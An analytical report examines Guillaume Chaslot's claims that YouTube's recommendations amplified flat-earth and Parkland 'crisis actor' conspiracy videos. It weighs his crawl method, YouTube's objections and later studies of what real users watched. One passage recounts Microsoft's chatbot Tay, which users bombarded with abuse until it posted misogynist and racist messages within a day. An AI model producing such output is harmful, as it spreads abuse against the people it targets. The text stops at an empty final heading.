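# Guillaume Chaslot's claims that YouTube amplified conspiracy theories and flat-earth videos

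## Who Chaslot is and what it means to say that YouTube amplified a video

Guillaume Chaslot is a French computer scientist and former Google engineer who worked in 2010 and 2011 on YouTube's recommendations, the videos the site suggests to viewers. From 2016 on, he argued that the recommendation system promoted conspiracy theories more than accurate information. His best-known example was videos claiming that the earth is flat. He later made the same argument about videos that called survivors of the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, "crisis actors" (performers paid to pose as victims). In 2019, he welcomed YouTube's decision to recommend fewer conspiracy videos.

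### From Go programs to AlgoTransparency

Chaslot came to YouTube from research on games. Maastricht University awarded him a doctorate in September 2010 for his thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, on a method in which a program simulates many games from the current position before picking a move. The board game Go was especially hard for such programs, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Guillaume Chaslot* page, he worked on two Go programs, Mango and MoGo. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that he had wanted the most complex topic he could find.

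He started at YouTube the same year. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, an article for Wired, Chaslot (2019) writes that he worked on recommendations in 2010 and 2011 and that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. This "seemed harmless" to him then. He also worked on display advertising at Google, YouTube's parent company, according to MIT Technology Review (2018), and he stayed with Google until 2013.

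Google fired Chaslot and cited his job performance, but he maintains that the real reason was that he pushed too hard for changes, according to Tufekci's (2018) New York Times opinion piece, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. Chaslot told KQED that he proposed algorithms to shake people out of "filter bubbles", in which a viewer sees only more of the same. He said his manager advised against it, but he went ahead anyway and lost his job shortly afterwards. In a tweet reported by MediaPost, he said Google fired him for trying to give users more control over what the algorithms recommend.

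Both versions could be true, since an engineer who spends his time on a project his manager has turned down may well get a poor review for it. But Chaslot says he stopped working on recommendations in 2011, two years before he was dismissed, so either he pursued the project from another post or the retelling merges events from different years. This has little bearing on whether he was right about the videos, which other people could check.

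During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Chaslot wrote a program to track which videos YouTube recommended most. According to EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, he founded AlgoTransparency in 2017, a project and website that published the results of his crawls. In a crawl, a program starts from a few videos, follows the recommendations and records what YouTube suggests. The site had sections on elections, science and mass shootings. The project ran on small grants, later with a Mozilla fellowship, and worked mainly with journalists.

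### How a viewer reaches a video

Chaslot's complaint concerns recommendations, the videos YouTube chooses for a viewer who hasn't asked for anything in particular. Viewers also find videos through searches, channel subscriptions and links on other websites. In the years at issue, they could also use Trending, a public list of videos that were gaining views quickly, which was the same for all viewers in a country. A video's place on Trending is therefore not evidence about recommendations, although people often call both "the algorithm".

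YouTube explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, an article by an engineer who had spent more than a decade building the system, that recommendations appear mainly on the home page and in Up Next. Up Next is the list beside or after the video that is playing. With autoplay on, its first video starts by itself, so a viewer who does nothing still gets a recommendation. In YouTube's early days, the home page ranked videos by popularity and looked much the same to everyone. Few people watched the videos on it, and most viewing came from searches and links elsewhere. YouTube began work on a personalized system in 2008.

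Ten years later, about 70 percent of the time people spent watching YouTube came from recommendations, according to Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. He gave that figure at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2018, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018). CBS News' *CES* (2018), an account of the same talk, gives the figure as "more than 75 percent". Outside research supports the general point but doesn't establish the exact percentage. *Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks* (2019) cites earlier work that found search and recommendations to be the two dominant influences on what YouTube's users watch.

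Chaslot has often cited the 70 percent figure, but not always in the same form. In 2021 he told a committee of the UK Parliament that recommendations account for "more than 70% of all views" (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Views differ from watch time, since an hour-long lecture and a ten-second clip each count as one view. Mohan's figure also covers everything on the site, including music and football, so it doesn't show how much of the viewing of flat-earth videos came from recommendations. It is still relevant because when most viewing on such a large site comes through one system, a slight bias in what that system selects can affect many hours of viewing.

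### From clicks to watch time to "satisfaction"

When Chaslot joined, YouTube's recommendation system relied largely on which videos people watched in common. If many viewers of one video also watched another, the system treated the two as related. It then ranked the related videos by quality and the viewer's own tastes, and filtered the list for variety. Eleven Google employees described this system in a 2010 paper, which Linden (2011) quotes in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm*. They judged the recommendations by several measures, including the share that viewers clicked, the share of clicks that led to a substantial amount of watching, and the length of viewing sessions.

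Chaslot says that his task in 2010 and 2011 was to increase the time people spent on YouTube, while YouTube says it shifted its focus to watch time, the total time viewers spend watching, in 2012. Both can be true, because Google's engineers were already tracking session length in 2010. Engineers tuning the system could have aimed for longer viewing before YouTube declared it the goal of the whole site.

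Before 2012, YouTube designed its search and suggestions to drive views. A view starts with a click, and a misleading title or thumbnail can easily attract one. A YouTube engineer gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on what seems to be footage, and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time. It extended the change to search that October, and its announcement described the early results as "less clicking, more watching". When YouTube first used watch time in its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20 percent.

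YouTube explained its reasons in a post for video makers, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It said that longer watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they found, and that it would bring YouTube's partners more revenue. The system was to count the time viewers spent on a recommended video and on whatever they watched next, so it rewarded long sessions on the site.

Google later rebuilt the system using large neural networks trained on records of past viewing, a method known as deep learning. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the design, and The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) summarises it. One network narrows millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, using the viewer's watch and search history, location and demographic details. Another scores each candidate by its expected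 watch time, and YouTube shows the viewer the videos with the highest scores. This can produce a different ranking from counting clicks. Suppose one in ten viewers clicks on a video, and those who do watch for 20 minutes. Its expected watch time is 2 minutes each time YouTube shows it. If three in ten click on a video with a lurid thumbnail but stop watching after a minute, its expected watch time is only 0.3 minutes, so it ranks lower despite getting three times as many clicks.

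That calculation doesn't measure whether viewers were glad to have watched, and YouTube later added signals of what it calls satisfaction. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so a model trained on the answers predicts how the rest would have replied. YouTube also uses likes, dislikes and shares. A YouTube spokesperson told KQED that the system had changed in this way since Chaslot's time, with less weight on maximising watch time. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in use at YouTube that chooses a whole set of recommendations together to increase long-term satisfaction.

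AlgoTransparency, by contrast, states on its website that the "real objective" is still to maximise watch time. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because YouTube names the signals but doesn't publish how much each one counts. Satisfaction also doesn't establish accuracy, since YouTube's engineer concedes that a person may report being very satisfied by videos claiming the earth is flat.

### What Chaslot could know from the inside

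Much of this happened after Chaslot left. Scientific American reports that Google's AI division, Google Brain, took over YouTube's recommendations in 2015, two years after his dismissal and about four years after he last worked on them. He knew from his own work what managers had asked engineers to increase in 2010 and 2011, which gave him good reason to be suspicious, but he could not know from that work what a different system was recommending in 2016 or 2018. His claims about 2016 to 2019 rest on data collected from outside the company by a program that followed recommendations from an account with no viewing history.

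Chaslot told the parliamentary committee that regulators had no great need to see the code, because "what matters is what it does in the end". That seems right, but an outsider sees only part of what the system does. Chaslot pointed out to the committee that YouTube tells channel owners how often it has recommended their videos, though YouTube does not give the public those counts. A crawl samples only the recommendations that one kind of account receives, so it cannot add up what YouTube showed to everyone else, most of whom get recommendations shaped by their viewing history.

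### Three claims in one sentence

"YouTube promoted flat earth" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

It can be a claim about volume: YouTube recommended flat-earth videos many times. A full count of recommendations would settle it.

Saying that YouTube amplified a video can mean that YouTube recommended it more often than a fair comparison would predict, so the claim depends on which comparison is used. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *youtube recommends alternative facts* (2017) reports that in Chaslot's crawls, some 90 percent of the videos recommended after a search on the earth's shape favoured a flat earth. Compared with scientific opinion, that share suggests strong amplification. But YouTube's engineer notes that people upload far more flat-earth videos than videos saying the earth is round. Compared with what people upload, a list made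 up mostly of flat-earth videos might show no amplification at all.

Saying that YouTube amplified flat-earth videos can also mean that its recommendations led people to think the earth is flat. Counting recommendations can't establish this. It requires evidence about what viewers thought before and after the recommendations, and about what they would have come to think anyway.

An invented example shows the difference between volume, amplification and persuasion. Suppose that in one month a video site makes 10 billion recommendations, and 1 million of them are for flat-earth videos. A newspaper could truthfully report that the site recommended flat-earth videos a million times, but that is 1 recommendation in 10,000. Suppose that when the same people use the site's search, 2 results in every 10,000 are flat-earth videos. Recommendations then show such videos half as often as search does,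 so by that comparison the site is playing them down. Suppose also that 50,000 people watch one of the recommended videos, most of them for amusement. If the same 500 viewers believe the earth is flat before and after watching, the video has changed nobody's mind.

Changing the figure for search changes only whether the recommendations amplified flat-earth videos. If only 1 search result in 100,000 were a flat-earth video, the site would be recommending such videos at ten times the rate of search, but there would still be 500 believers. Recommendations could also create believers without amplification, if search stayed at its original level and 200 viewers were persuaded.

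People discussing YouTube in public often treated the three claims as one. Chaslot told EU DisinfoLab that the algorithm was producing more flat-earth than round-earth videos, which is a claim about what YouTube recommended. Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", which is a claim about its effect on viewers. But her evidence, which came from her own browsing, Chaslot's program and a Wall Street Journal investigation he had helped with, was about the videos YouTube suggested. Chaslot also made a claim about viewers in February 2019, when he tweeted that YouTube's change of policy would "save thousands", as quoted in Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019). That could be true only if the old recommendations were harming people, and his crawls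 recorded videos without measuring viewers' opinions.

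## What Chaslot counted: flat-earth videos and the Parkland "crisis actor" videos

Chaslot first used his crawl to see what YouTube recommended after searches for the candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. He later gave it other phrases, including "is the earth flat or round?" For each phrase the program worked as follows:

1. It searches YouTube for the phrase and takes the top results as its starting videos.
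2. It records the top few videos in Up Next for each starting video.
3. It opens each of those videos, records their Up Next lists, and carries on for a set number of layers.
4. It counts how often each video came up and ranks the videos by that count.

In *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues describe the program's settings in detail because they later ran a modified version. The user chooses the search phrase, the number of starting videos, the number of recommendations to follow from each video, and the number of layers. If all three numbers are five, the program collects 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 entries. Many are duplicates, which makes it possible to rank videos by how many others they appear beside.

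Chaslot's team published the code, so anyone could run it with a different phrase. AlgoTransparency also suggests a manual check in which a person searches for a candidate's name, then clicks the first recommended video six times in a row. The program does this many times and averages the results.

Chaslot used an account with no viewing history, skipping a step that is common in studies using "sock puppets", automated accounts that stand in for viewers. According to *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2023), a sock puppet usually watches training videos first so that YouTube can tailor recommendations to its history.

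His ranking also gives every appearance the same weight. Suppose YouTube recommends one video beside 40 clips with a hundred viewers each, and another beside a single clip with five million viewers. If the crawl visits all 41 clips, the first video ranks far above the second, although YouTube has shown the second to many more people.

### Ninety percent, ten times, hundreds of millions

In 2017, Chaslot compared the first twenty recommended videos for several questions with the results of Google and YouTube searches for the same questions. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, summarised his findings on its blog. The 90 percent figure for flat-earth videos comes from the question "is the earth flat or round?" On climate change, 70 percent of the recommended videos called it a hoax, compared with 25 percent of Google's first twenty results. If these percentages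 are all out of twenty, they represent 18 flat-earth videos, 14 climate-hoax videos and 5 Google results, and reclassifying one video would change a percentage by five points.

The gap on climate is wide, but Google searches the whole web, including newspapers and scientific institutions, while YouTube can recommend only videos uploaded to it. YouTube's own search is a better comparison because it draws on the same videos. Chaslot made that comparison too, but the Utrecht summary gives only the Google figure.

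A later count of climate videos found a much lower share than Chaslot's 70 percent. The campaign group Avaaz collected more than 5,000 videos and found misinformation in 16 percent of the top 100 related videos for "global warming" and 9 percent for "climate change", according to MediaWell. Chaslot didn't necessarily miscount, since Avaaz worked later, looked further down the list and used different phrases. But the lower figures are a reason not to assume that 70 percent holds for YouTube over time.

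Chaslot later said that YouTube had promoted flat-earth videos "~10x" more than round-earth ones. This fits the 90 percent figure if nearly all the other videos defended a round earth, because 90 to 10 is a ratio of nine to one. If half of the others took no side, the ratio would be 18 to one. Also, 90 percent is a share of the videos on a list, while "promoted 10x more" sounds like a count of recommendations, and some videos on the list came up more often than others. The "~10x" figure is most likely the 2017 result in round numbers, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

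On 19 November 2018, Chaslot tweeted that the algorithm he had helped build "still recommends the flat earth theory by the *hundreds of millions*", as quoted in TechnoLlama's *The disinformation factory or why YouTube loves the flat earth*. The tweet contains no calculation, and his crawl could not have produced the figure, since it samples recommendations made to its own account. That April, he had himself explained to MIT Technology Review why it is hard to work out a video's recommendations from its views. A video with 2.5 million views, he said, might have needed 50 million recommendations to get them, or only 500,000 and a lot of sharing, and outsiders have no way to tell which is right.

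The number is still plausible because YouTube is so large. YouTube (2019) wrote on its official blog that it recommended more than 200 million videos a day on its home page alone. That implies at least 73 billion recommendations a year, even if each video appeared only once a day. Four hundred million flat-earth recommendations in a year would be about half a percent of that minimum, and a much smaller share of the true total. Mark Sargent, a prominent maker of flat-earth videos, got a steady stream of traffic from YouTube's algorithms for four years, according to a Wired article reposted by VideoNuze. This is some evidence that YouTube recommended such videos a great deal, but it does not show how many times.

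Of Chaslot's figures, only the percentages come with a published method, which consists of a stated question, a short list of videos and code that others could run. He also published more about flat earth, but no new percentages. In April 2018, the most common words in the most-recommended videos for his question included "flat", "NASA", "proof" and "secret", though a video debunking the theory might well use the first three. In November he posted a list of flat-earth videos that YouTube had promoted and wrote that flat earth was "not a 'small bug'", according to Packt's *Is the YouTube algorithm's promoting of AlternativeFacts like Flat Earth*.

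### Does anyone upload round-earth videos?

YouTube's engineer noted that people upload far more flat-earth videos than videos saying the earth is round. People who make astronomy videos almost always take a round earth for granted, and few people make videos to argue for it. Those who believe the earth is flat have a reason to make many videos about its shape.

On his blog TechnoLlama, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz names several channels devoted to debunking flat earth, as well as *Is Earth Actually Flat?*, an episode by the popular science channel Vsauce. With a few exceptions, the debunking channels are much less popular than the flat-earth ones. There were evidently few enough debunking videos for people to complain. Weiss (2019), covering research on flat-earthers, relays a call for more videos that say the earth is round.

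So part of the 90 percent probably reflects what people upload. It is hard to say how much, because the recommendations could also make debunking videos less popular. If YouTube seldom suggests a debunking video, few people watch it, and its maker has less reason to make another. To separate the two effects, one would need to compare the share of flat-earth videos among all uploads that address the question with their share among the recommendations. Chaslot's figure gives only the share among the recommendations. It is good evidence that someone who asked YouTube this question in 2017 and followed Up Next would see mostly flat-earth videos.

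### Parkland: Trending, search and Up Next

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The rumour that "crisis actors" were involved did not start on YouTube. *We Studied Thousands of Anonymous Posts About the Parkland Attack* (Timberg and Harwell, 2018) reports that 47 minutes after the news broke, people on the anonymous message board 8chan were planning to look for "crisis actors". *YouTube Pulls Alex Jones Video Saying Student Anti-Gun Activists Were Actors* (Morris, 2018) reports that within hours Alex Jones, who runs the conspiracy outlet InfoWars, was speculating on the radio that somebody had engineered the attack.

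A week later, on 21 February, the top video on YouTube's Trending list accused David Hogg, a 17-year-old survivor who had been campaigning for gun control, of being an actor. It was a local CBS report from 2017 in which Hogg talked about filming a friend's confrontation with a lifeguard in California. The uploader's description read only "David Hogg The Actor", Tubefilter's *YouTube's Top Trending Video This Morning Promoted Conspiracy Theory* (2018) reported that day. The video had more than 200,000 views before YouTube removed it for breaking its harassment rules, according to Gadgets 360's *YouTube Excels at Recommending Videos but Not at Detecting Hoaxes*, reprinted from the Washington Post.

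YouTube said that "our system misclassified it" because the video contained footage from an authoritative news source, and that it had acted as soon as it became aware of the video. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Blamed Its "System" For Letting A Conspiracy Video* points out that a HuffPost reporter had publicly flagged the video at 9:43 that morning, more than two hours before YouTube announced the removal. The misclassification explanation is believable. An algorithm compiles Trending from view counts, how fast they are growing and how new a video is, and this clip really was a news report. Only the four-word description identified it as a conspiracy video, and YouTube planned to have its software check descriptions too.

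Trending is separate from recommendations, so none of this concerns the system that Chaslot worked on or crawled. BuzzFeed News also found several videos attacking Hogg in YouTube's search results for his name, and YouTube conceded that its efforts to favour reliable news in search were in some cases not "working quickly enough". Google's web search did better, with articles debunking the rumour at the top, although its autocomplete often added "actor" to Hogg's name.

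The evidence on Up Next comes mainly from Jonathan Albright, research director at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. He searched for "crisis actor" through YouTube's API, got 256 videos, and collected the Up Next recommendations for each. Quartz reports that the recommendations led to nearly 9,000 videos with almost 4 billion total views. Their subjects ranged from 9/11 and the moon landing to the murder of JonBenét Ramsey.

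News stories overstated this by describing it as a network of 9,000 conspiracy videos. Quartz went through Albright's data and found reports by CNN and MSNBC, programmes debunking the rumours, and a clip of Eminem teaching the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel to rap. The 4 billion views include all of these, as well as views that came from searches and links. Albright estimated that 50 top conspiracy videos about mass shootings had around 50 million views, little more than 1 percent of the total. He also searched for "crisis actor", a phrase often typed by people already looking for the theory. He did establish that YouTube connected the Parkland rumour to a large stock of older conspiracy videos, so that a viewer who came for one could easily move on to the others.

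Albright's study often appears alongside Chaslot's work, and the two are easily confused. Tufekci discussed both in her New York Times essay that March, and Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) includes both in the same list of links. Chaslot's own contribution on Parkland was smaller. According to Tubefilter (2018), AlgoTransparency used "Parkland shooting" as one of its search phrases, alongside others such as "Donald Trump" and "dinosaurs", and listed the videos that YouTube recommended most often for it. Chaslot's example of a video with 2.5 million views also involved a search for "Parkland shooting", but the example was hypothetical, meant to show what YouTube does not disclose. AlgoTransparency also lists Timberg and Harwell's investigation among the news reports that drew on its data or analyses, without specifying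 what it supplied. None of this material provides a Parkland figure comparable to the 90 percent for flat earth.

### YouTube's objections

Google said it "strongly disagreed" with Chaslot's research when the Guardian published his election findings in February 2018. By his account, which Columbia Journalism Review reported that year, representatives of Google and YouTube tried to talk the newspaper out of running the story and promised a blog post refuting him. The magazine found that the post had not appeared. Without it, outsiders had nothing to check Chaslot's numbers against, though its absence doesn't prove him right.

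The company was more specific in 2019, when it disputed a different result. After the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Chaslot said that YouTube had recommended a video about it from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, from more channels than any other analysis. AlgoTransparency was by then monitoring more than 800 channels. Google replied that it had "been unable to reproduce the results here", as with most of the project's assertions, and that the method did not reflect how recommendations work. Chaslot answered that he would love to know of any discrepancies, and that Google could settle the matter by sharing which videos YouTube recommends. The Next Web's *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) reports both sides.

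Chaslot has the stronger argument here. Recommendations change from day to day and differ between accounts, so a second crawl can easily give a different result even if the first was accurate. Google didn't need a second crawl, because it could look up how often it had recommended the RT video and to whom. But his reply doesn't show that the particular number was right, and a dispute about RT in 2019 has little bearing on a flat-earth count from 2017.

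The objection that a crawler with no watch history isn't a real viewer is harder to answer. AlgoTransparency acknowledges that YouTube personalizes some of its recommendations. Tracking Exposed, a project that praises AlgoTransparency, collects recommendations from volunteers instead, because it holds that a test shouldn't rely on a single point of observation. Still, the missing history did not necessarily inflate Chaslot's figures. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* describes an experiment in which accounts that had watched conspiracy videos were quickly recommended a much larger proportion of them, and this was harder to reverse than to cause. An account with no history may therefore be shown fewer conspiracy videos than a flat-earther would see, but more than someone who watches only physics lectures would.

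### An outside team runs the crawl

Alfano and colleagues, a group of philosophers and a programmer, tested the method more formally in August and September 2019. They registered their prediction in advance so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. Chaslot had asked what YouTube recommends to someone who brings up a conspiracy theory, but Alfano's group asked whether recommendations lead to conspiracy theories from largely unrelated subjects. They chose six: tiny houses, fitness, natural foods, martial arts, firearms, and "gurus", including Ben Shapiro and Jordan Peterson.

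They wrote five search phrases for each subject and followed five recommendations from every video through five layers, which gave 117,150 entries. Their account had no history and appeared to be in St. Louis, Missouri. For each subject, they picked the 100 videos that a viewer clicking recommendations at random would be most likely to reach. Three people then rated each video 1 if it contained no conspiracy theory, 2 if it claimed that powerful forces influence its subject, and 3 if it also claimed that those forces systematically distort the evidence. The table shows the share of the available videos rated 2 or 3.

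| Starting subject | Predicted rank | Share rated 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gurus | joint 1st | 47.5% |
| Natural foods | 3rd | 11.5% |
| Firearms | joint 1st | 9.6% |
| Fitness | 5th | 7.2% |
| Martial arts | 4th | 3.4% |
| Tiny houses | 6th | 3.0% |

The prediction was right about the top and the bottom and slightly off in between. The figure for gurus stands out, but a 2 is a low threshold. Even a perfectly accurate video arguing that lobbyists shape what people eat might meet it. The raters also differed fairly often. Their agreement was 0.445 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

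Video length alone doesn't explain the ranking. The top guru videos were the longest, averaging 57 minutes, but those on tiny houses were the second longest, at 27 minutes, and had the fewest conspiracy theories. The most severe conspiracy theories appeared for several subjects in the first layer but for only one beyond it, so the results didn't get steadily worse with every click. Guru videos, however, took up more of the list as the crawl went deeper, and they made up almost all of the fifth layer.

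The study's researchers, topics and ratings were independent of Chaslot's, but its tool was not, so it shares the weakness of the blank account. It also took place months after YouTube had begun to cut back its recommendations of conspiracy videos, and it did not include a flat-earth search. It does confirm that his kind of crawl turns up conspiracy theories when other researchers use it, even from innocuous starting points. Alfano and colleagues say they could not tell whether YouTube promoted conspiracy theories more than a neutral system would have, because they had no such system for comparison.

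## Why he thought the system favoured conspiracy theories, and whether it made believers

Chaslot's crawls recorded what YouTube recommended, but not why. His explanation was a feedback loop in which a few very heavy viewers shape what YouTube offers everyone else. He traced his concern to a long bus ride through France in 2014. The man next to him was watching videos about a secret government plan to kill a quarter of the population, each starting automatically when the last one ended. Chaslot tried to explain that the recommendation engine was just recommending more of the same, according to *But there are so many of them*, a blog post quoting a press account of the journey.

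Chaslot described the loop in February 2019, in a series of tweets about a man he called Brian. Paste's *YouTube Is Finally Regulating the Conspiratorial Garbage Their Platform Is Famous For* reproduces the tweets. Brian was an in-law of Chaslot's best friend. After his father died in a motorcycle accident, Brian became depressed and started watching YouTube videos about the flat earth, aliens and other conspiracy theories. By Chaslot's account, he stopped working, stopped seeing friends and no longer trusted anyone.

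Chaslot described the same loop in his Wired article that July. Together with his other explanations, it makes an argument in six steps:

1. YouTube tunes its recommendations to increase watch time, because more watching brings in more advertising.
2. The people who watch most have the most influence on what the system learns.
3. People who believe conspiracy theories and distrust other media watch a great deal.
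4. The system therefore recommends the videos they watch to other people.
5. Video makers notice the views and produce more videos of the same kind.
6. Some of the new viewers come to believe what they see and become heavy viewers themselves.

Steps 1 to 4 would be enough to explain why YouTube amplified conspiracy videos. Only step 6 is about whether anyone changed their mind.

### How much heavy viewers count

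People disagree about how much watch time has counted since YouTube added measures of satisfaction. In October 2021 Chaslot told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that such systems use many kinds of data, but that watch time is usually the most powerful. The disagreement matters less to his argument than it seems to, because Brian would probably have given flat-earth videos five stars, and a system tuned to satisfaction could learn from his ratings too.

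An example with invented numbers illustrates the claim about heavy viewers. If 99 people watch YouTube for ten minutes a day and one person watches for ten hours, that person supplies 600 of the 1,590 minutes, or 38 percent. If the system learned equally from every minute, that one viewer would have more than a third of the influence.

Chaslot had identified a real weakness, but by 2016 Google's engineers had corrected for it in one part of the system. Covington and Adams describe taking the same number of training examples from every user, so that a small group of very active people would not dominate. In the invented case, that would cut the heavy viewer's influence from 38 percent to 1 percent. They describe doing this in the network that picks candidate videos, but the network that ranks those videos still favoured long watching. Outsiders can't tell how much influence heavy viewers still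 had overall.

Chaslot reasoned that conspiracy believers watch more than other people because someone who thinks newspapers and television are lying will spend more time on YouTube instead. According to The Next Web, a Google spokesperson said at a 2019 conference in Brussels that the company's own studies showed that people engaged more with quality content. Chaslot was more inclined to believe Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that borderline content was more engaging. Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher who gave evidence alongside Chaslot in 2021, told the committee that misinformation on Facebook drew six times as much engagement as factual news in the United States.

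Edelson measured engagement on Facebook, though, where it includes comments and shares, and a post that makes people angry can collect many of those without holding their attention for long. The nearest evidence from YouTube is a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Techdirt's *The Whole YouTube Radicalizes People Story Doesn't Seem To Have Much Evidence* (2021). They examined the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019 and found that people who watched far-right channels were more engaged than the average news viewer. That fits Chaslot's premise, although far-right politics and conspiracy theories only partly overlap.

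### From Brian to other viewers

Chaslot wrote that the AI "considers Brian as a model that should be reproduced". He compared it with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from users' messages. Users bombarded Tay with abuse, and within 24 hours it was producing misogynist and racist messages, according to *YouTube announces it will no longer recommend conspiracy videos* (Rosenblatt, 2019).

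Tay is a good example of software picking up the habits of its most active users against its makers' wishes, but those users were trying to corrupt it, whereas Brian was only watching videos. Tay also posted in public, while YouTube recommends different videos to different viewers. If YouTube's system has learned that flat-earth videos hold the attention of people like Brian, there is little reason for it to show them to someone who watches only cookery videos.

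His evidence to Parliament describes more accurately how a personalized system works. He said that the algorithm looks for "the rabbit hole that is closest to your interests" rather than the perfect video for each person. A small part of the population may then see disinformation again and again, while everyone else sees none and doesn't know it is there. He had already said in Wired that as the system gets better at predicting who wants harmful videos, fewer other people come across them and report them.

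This claim differs from the one about Brian. If heavy viewers skew everyone's recommendations, ordinary viewers should see more and more conspiracy videos. If the system instead draws each person deeper into what they already watch, most people should see very few conspiracy videos, and those who already watch something similar should see a lot.

*Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* describes an experiment that fits the second claim. Automated accounts that watched conspiracy videos had to watch no more than 15 before YouTube offered them many more. The experiment shows how YouTube responds to a viewer who keeps watching one kind of video, but not how many people do so.

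The part of his argument about video makers has been tested less. In a late 2019 talk, described in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), Chaslot said that makers see divisive videos doing well and produce more of them. By his count, secureteam10, a channel he accused of making deceptive claims, had half a billion views. YouTube also shares its profits from such videos with their makers, as Ballard (2023) points out in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*.

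But in the same talk, Chaslot also attributed the success of flat-earth videos to their makers, who belong to a very active community and put a lot of work into the videos. Such committed people might have uploaded just as many without recommendations. Testing this would require comparing uploads before and after a change in what YouTube recommended.

### What real users watched

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study is especially useful because three of its four years came before YouTube began cutting back its recommendations of conspiracy videos in January 2019. Most of the news people watched on YouTube came from mainstream, largely centrist channels. Viewers of far-right channels remained "a small and stable percentage of news consumers". The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos, and people who watched those videos tended to visit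 similar sites elsewhere on the web. Viewing of what the researchers call "anti-woke" channels grew, but they found no clear evidence that those channels led people to the far right.

If people like Brian had been tilting everyone's recommendations towards the far right, the far right's share of viewers would probably have grown. The lack of such growth is fairly strong evidence against a general drift in political news. It is weaker evidence about flat earth, because the researchers worked from a list of political news channels. They could also easily have missed a rare effect. If recommendations had converted one person in 100,000, a panel of 300,000 would contain about three converts.

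In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen and colleagues (2022) combined survey answers from 1,181 Americans with records of what those people did online in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who had already expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links from other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely followed the ones they saw.

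Ballard, a data scientist who has studied conspiracy videos, suggests from the same results that YouTube may now be promoting fringe channels to the people most likely to believe them. About half of these channels' views still came from referrals within YouTube, much the same as for mainstream channels.

Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2017 because YouTube had recommended it would appear in data from 2020 as a person who had sought it out. Chen and colleagues' survey measured participants' resentment before the viewing they recorded, but not before everything the participants had ever watched on YouTube. Their results therefore show who was watching in 2020, but are weaker evidence of how those viewers first came to watch.

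Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) separated YouTube's recommendations from viewers' choices in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*. Between 29 October and 8 December 2020, they had 361 Americans log in to their own YouTube accounts and start from a randomly assigned video. Each person then clicked 20 recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second on the list, so someone worried about election fraud couldn't steer the session towards the subject. A browser extension recorded what YouTube recommended at each step.

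The users who most doubted the election result got about eight more recommendations for videos about election fraud than those who doubted it least, out of roughly 410 recommendations each. CSMaP's *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election-Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical about*, a summary from the researchers' centre at New York University, says the most doubtful users got three times as many. Together, the two figures imply about 12 such videos for the most doubtful users and 4 for the least doubtful, or 3 percent and 1 percent of their recommendations.

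The ratio is large, but both numbers are small. It is also what you would expect from Chaslot's remark about the nearest rabbit hole. But the extra videos included both neutral reports and endorsements of Donald Trump's claims. The researchers also did not control for subscriptions, so some of the doubters may simply have subscribed to channels that started covering election fraud that autumn. The researchers did not test whether seeing the videos made anyone more doubtful.

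Researchers at New York University also studied whether recommendations grew more extreme as people clicked. They describe their working paper in *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, published by Brookings. One of the researchers told The Markup that for about 3 percent of participants, the recommendations became both more extreme and narrower during the task. It would be reckless to apply that figure to YouTube's 2 billion users, because the participants were clicking on instruction and the researchers were measuring political ideology rather than belief in conspiracy theories.

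All the 2020 data is also limited because YouTube had by then spent more than a year trying to recommend fewer conspiracy videos. If ordinary viewers rarely saw them in 2020, the change may have worked, or there may never have been many to remove. Ballard leaves both possibilities open for rabbit holes, and Chen and colleagues mention the 2019 changes as a possible explanation for their results.

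The same caution applies to findings that seem to support Chaslot. Doubters got more election-fraud videos in late 2020, but this does not show that the 2017 system treated flat-earthers the same way. Nobody outside Google can run the old system again, so a new experiment can't test it. The public evidence for 2016 to 2018 consists mainly of viewers' later recollections and data recorded at the time, including Chaslot's crawls and Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing data.

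### Flat-earthers' own accounts

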